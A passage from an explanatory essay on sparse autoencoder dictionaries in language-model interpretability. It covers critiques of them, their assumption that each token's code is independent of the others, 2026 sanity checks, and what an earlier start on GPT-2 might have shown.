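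Marks is right that the classifiers with few features are weak evidence about whether a dictionary is complete. But his objection does not apply to the linear probe that Smith and colleagues trained on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on the number of features used. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it lost less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of request and 0.048 on new ones. The reconstruction had therefore dropped information that mattered for recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar forms.

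McGrath's objection is harder to answer with a benchmark, because nobody can score unexpected discoveries in the same way. Most of the remaining argument for dictionaries depends on that objection. In later comments, Marks himself called dictionaries a tool for "fancy clustering" with some connection to the model's mechanisms, and said that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of features had good reason to be disappointed.

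### Text as a sequence

Another criticism is of the 1990s objective itself. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues that sparse coding makes an assumption that suits images but not text.

The objective adds up a penalty for each data point. For a passage of T tokens, the total penalty is

λ‖a₁‖₁ + λ‖a₂‖₁ + … + λ‖a_T‖₁

Minimising the whole objective amounts to finding the most probable codes, if the probability of a set of codes before seeing the data is proportional to

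exp(−λ‖a₁‖₁) × exp(−λ‖a₂‖₁) × … × exp(−λ‖a_T‖₁)

Because this is a product with one factor per token, it treats each token's code as independent of the others. It also assumes the same expected sparsity throughout the passage. Olshausen and Field used patches cut from photographs, so they had little reason to consider the order of the data.

Lubana and colleagues checked both assumptions on the activations of two language models. The activations for up to 100 preceding tokens accounted for as much as 80% of the variance in the next token's activation. The number of dimensions the activations occupied also grew steadily along a passage, which suggests that later tokens need more features than early ones. A dictionary with a fixed number of active features may then describe two very similar activations with different sets of features.

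Their alternative splits each activation into a part predictable from the context and a new part, and requires only the new part to be sparse. They report that it divides stories into events and correctly handles sentences whose opening words mislead the reader, both of which ordinary sparse autoencoders do badly.

Under the independence assumption, a feature can still stay active throughout a passage, but an autoencoder gets no help from the context in finding it. Yun and her co-authors found factors in BERT that responded to structure across a long stretch of text. The fixed budget seems the more serious problem, because it can break up structure that the activations contain.

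### Dictionaries in 2026

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) reported that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data. Heap and colleagues had used Conjecture's 2022 recipe to recover nearly all of the features in their own artificial data. Success evidently depends on how researchers construct the data, so the early successes are less reassuring than they seemed.

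Dictionaries were nevertheless one of the main methods of interpretability in 2026. Researchers kept publishing new encoders, training methods and tests for them, and Korznikov and colleagues themselves describe them as a promising tool that others have scaled to leading models. Expectations had changed more than the amount of research. Few people still treated a dictionary as a nearly complete list of what a model represents, and more saw it as a way to form guesses that another method would have to check.

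### What researchers could have learned from GPT-2

An earlier start would have meant working on the models of 2019 to 2021, so its value depends on how much of this was already visible in them. Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they trained autoencoders on both GPT-4 and the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model. Wherever they ran the same experiment on both, the results were qualitatively similar. The amount of training data an autoencoder needed grew with the size of the dictionary to the power of 0.6 for GPT-2 and 0.65 for GPT-4, so doubling the dictionary took about 52% more data for GPT-2 and 57% more for GPT-4.

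| Finding from 2024 to 2026 | Could a dictionary for GPT-2 have shown it? |
|---|---|
| How to set sparsity and keep units alive | Yes, with a design from 2013 |
| Rare concepts need larger dictionaries | Probably, on a smaller scale |
| Simple probes often do as well or better | Yes, for properties such as grammar or topic |
| Context predicts much of each activation | Probably, since it takes only a language model and text |
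| Random models can earn high automated scores | No, because automated scoring dates from 2023 |
| Features for deception, or for bugs in code | Mostly not |
| Detecting harmful requests despite jailbreaks | No, because GPT-2 was not a chat assistant |

Knowledge of how to train dictionaries would have carried over to later models, but researchers would still have had to train a new dictionary for each one. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy. With a head start of a year or two, a company could have had a working method ready when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, instead of fifteen months later. During that time, researchers would have had an extra tool for exploring the strongest models, though with the same faults it has now.

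An earlier comparison with probes might have been the more valuable gain. Language researchers in 2020 had labelled datasets, control tasks and long experience of debating what probes show. If dictionaries had been a popular rival to probes then, these researchers would probably have compared the two within a year or so. The people who took up dictionaries in 2023 mostly came from a different research tradition, and thorough comparisons appeared only in 2025. Earlier results could have spared researchers a good deal of work on small gains in reconstruction accuracy.

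An earlier start could also have ended the work too soon. If a dictionary trained on GPT-2 in 2020 had performed worse than a linear probe, researchers would have had little other evidence that the method was worthwhile, because the abstract features that impressed people in 2024 came from a far more capable model. Conjecture considered giving up after one inconclusive result, even though it had a theory that gave it a reason to continue. A group that started in 2019 without that theory might well have moved on if its dictionaries had performed worse than probes on the standard benchmarks.
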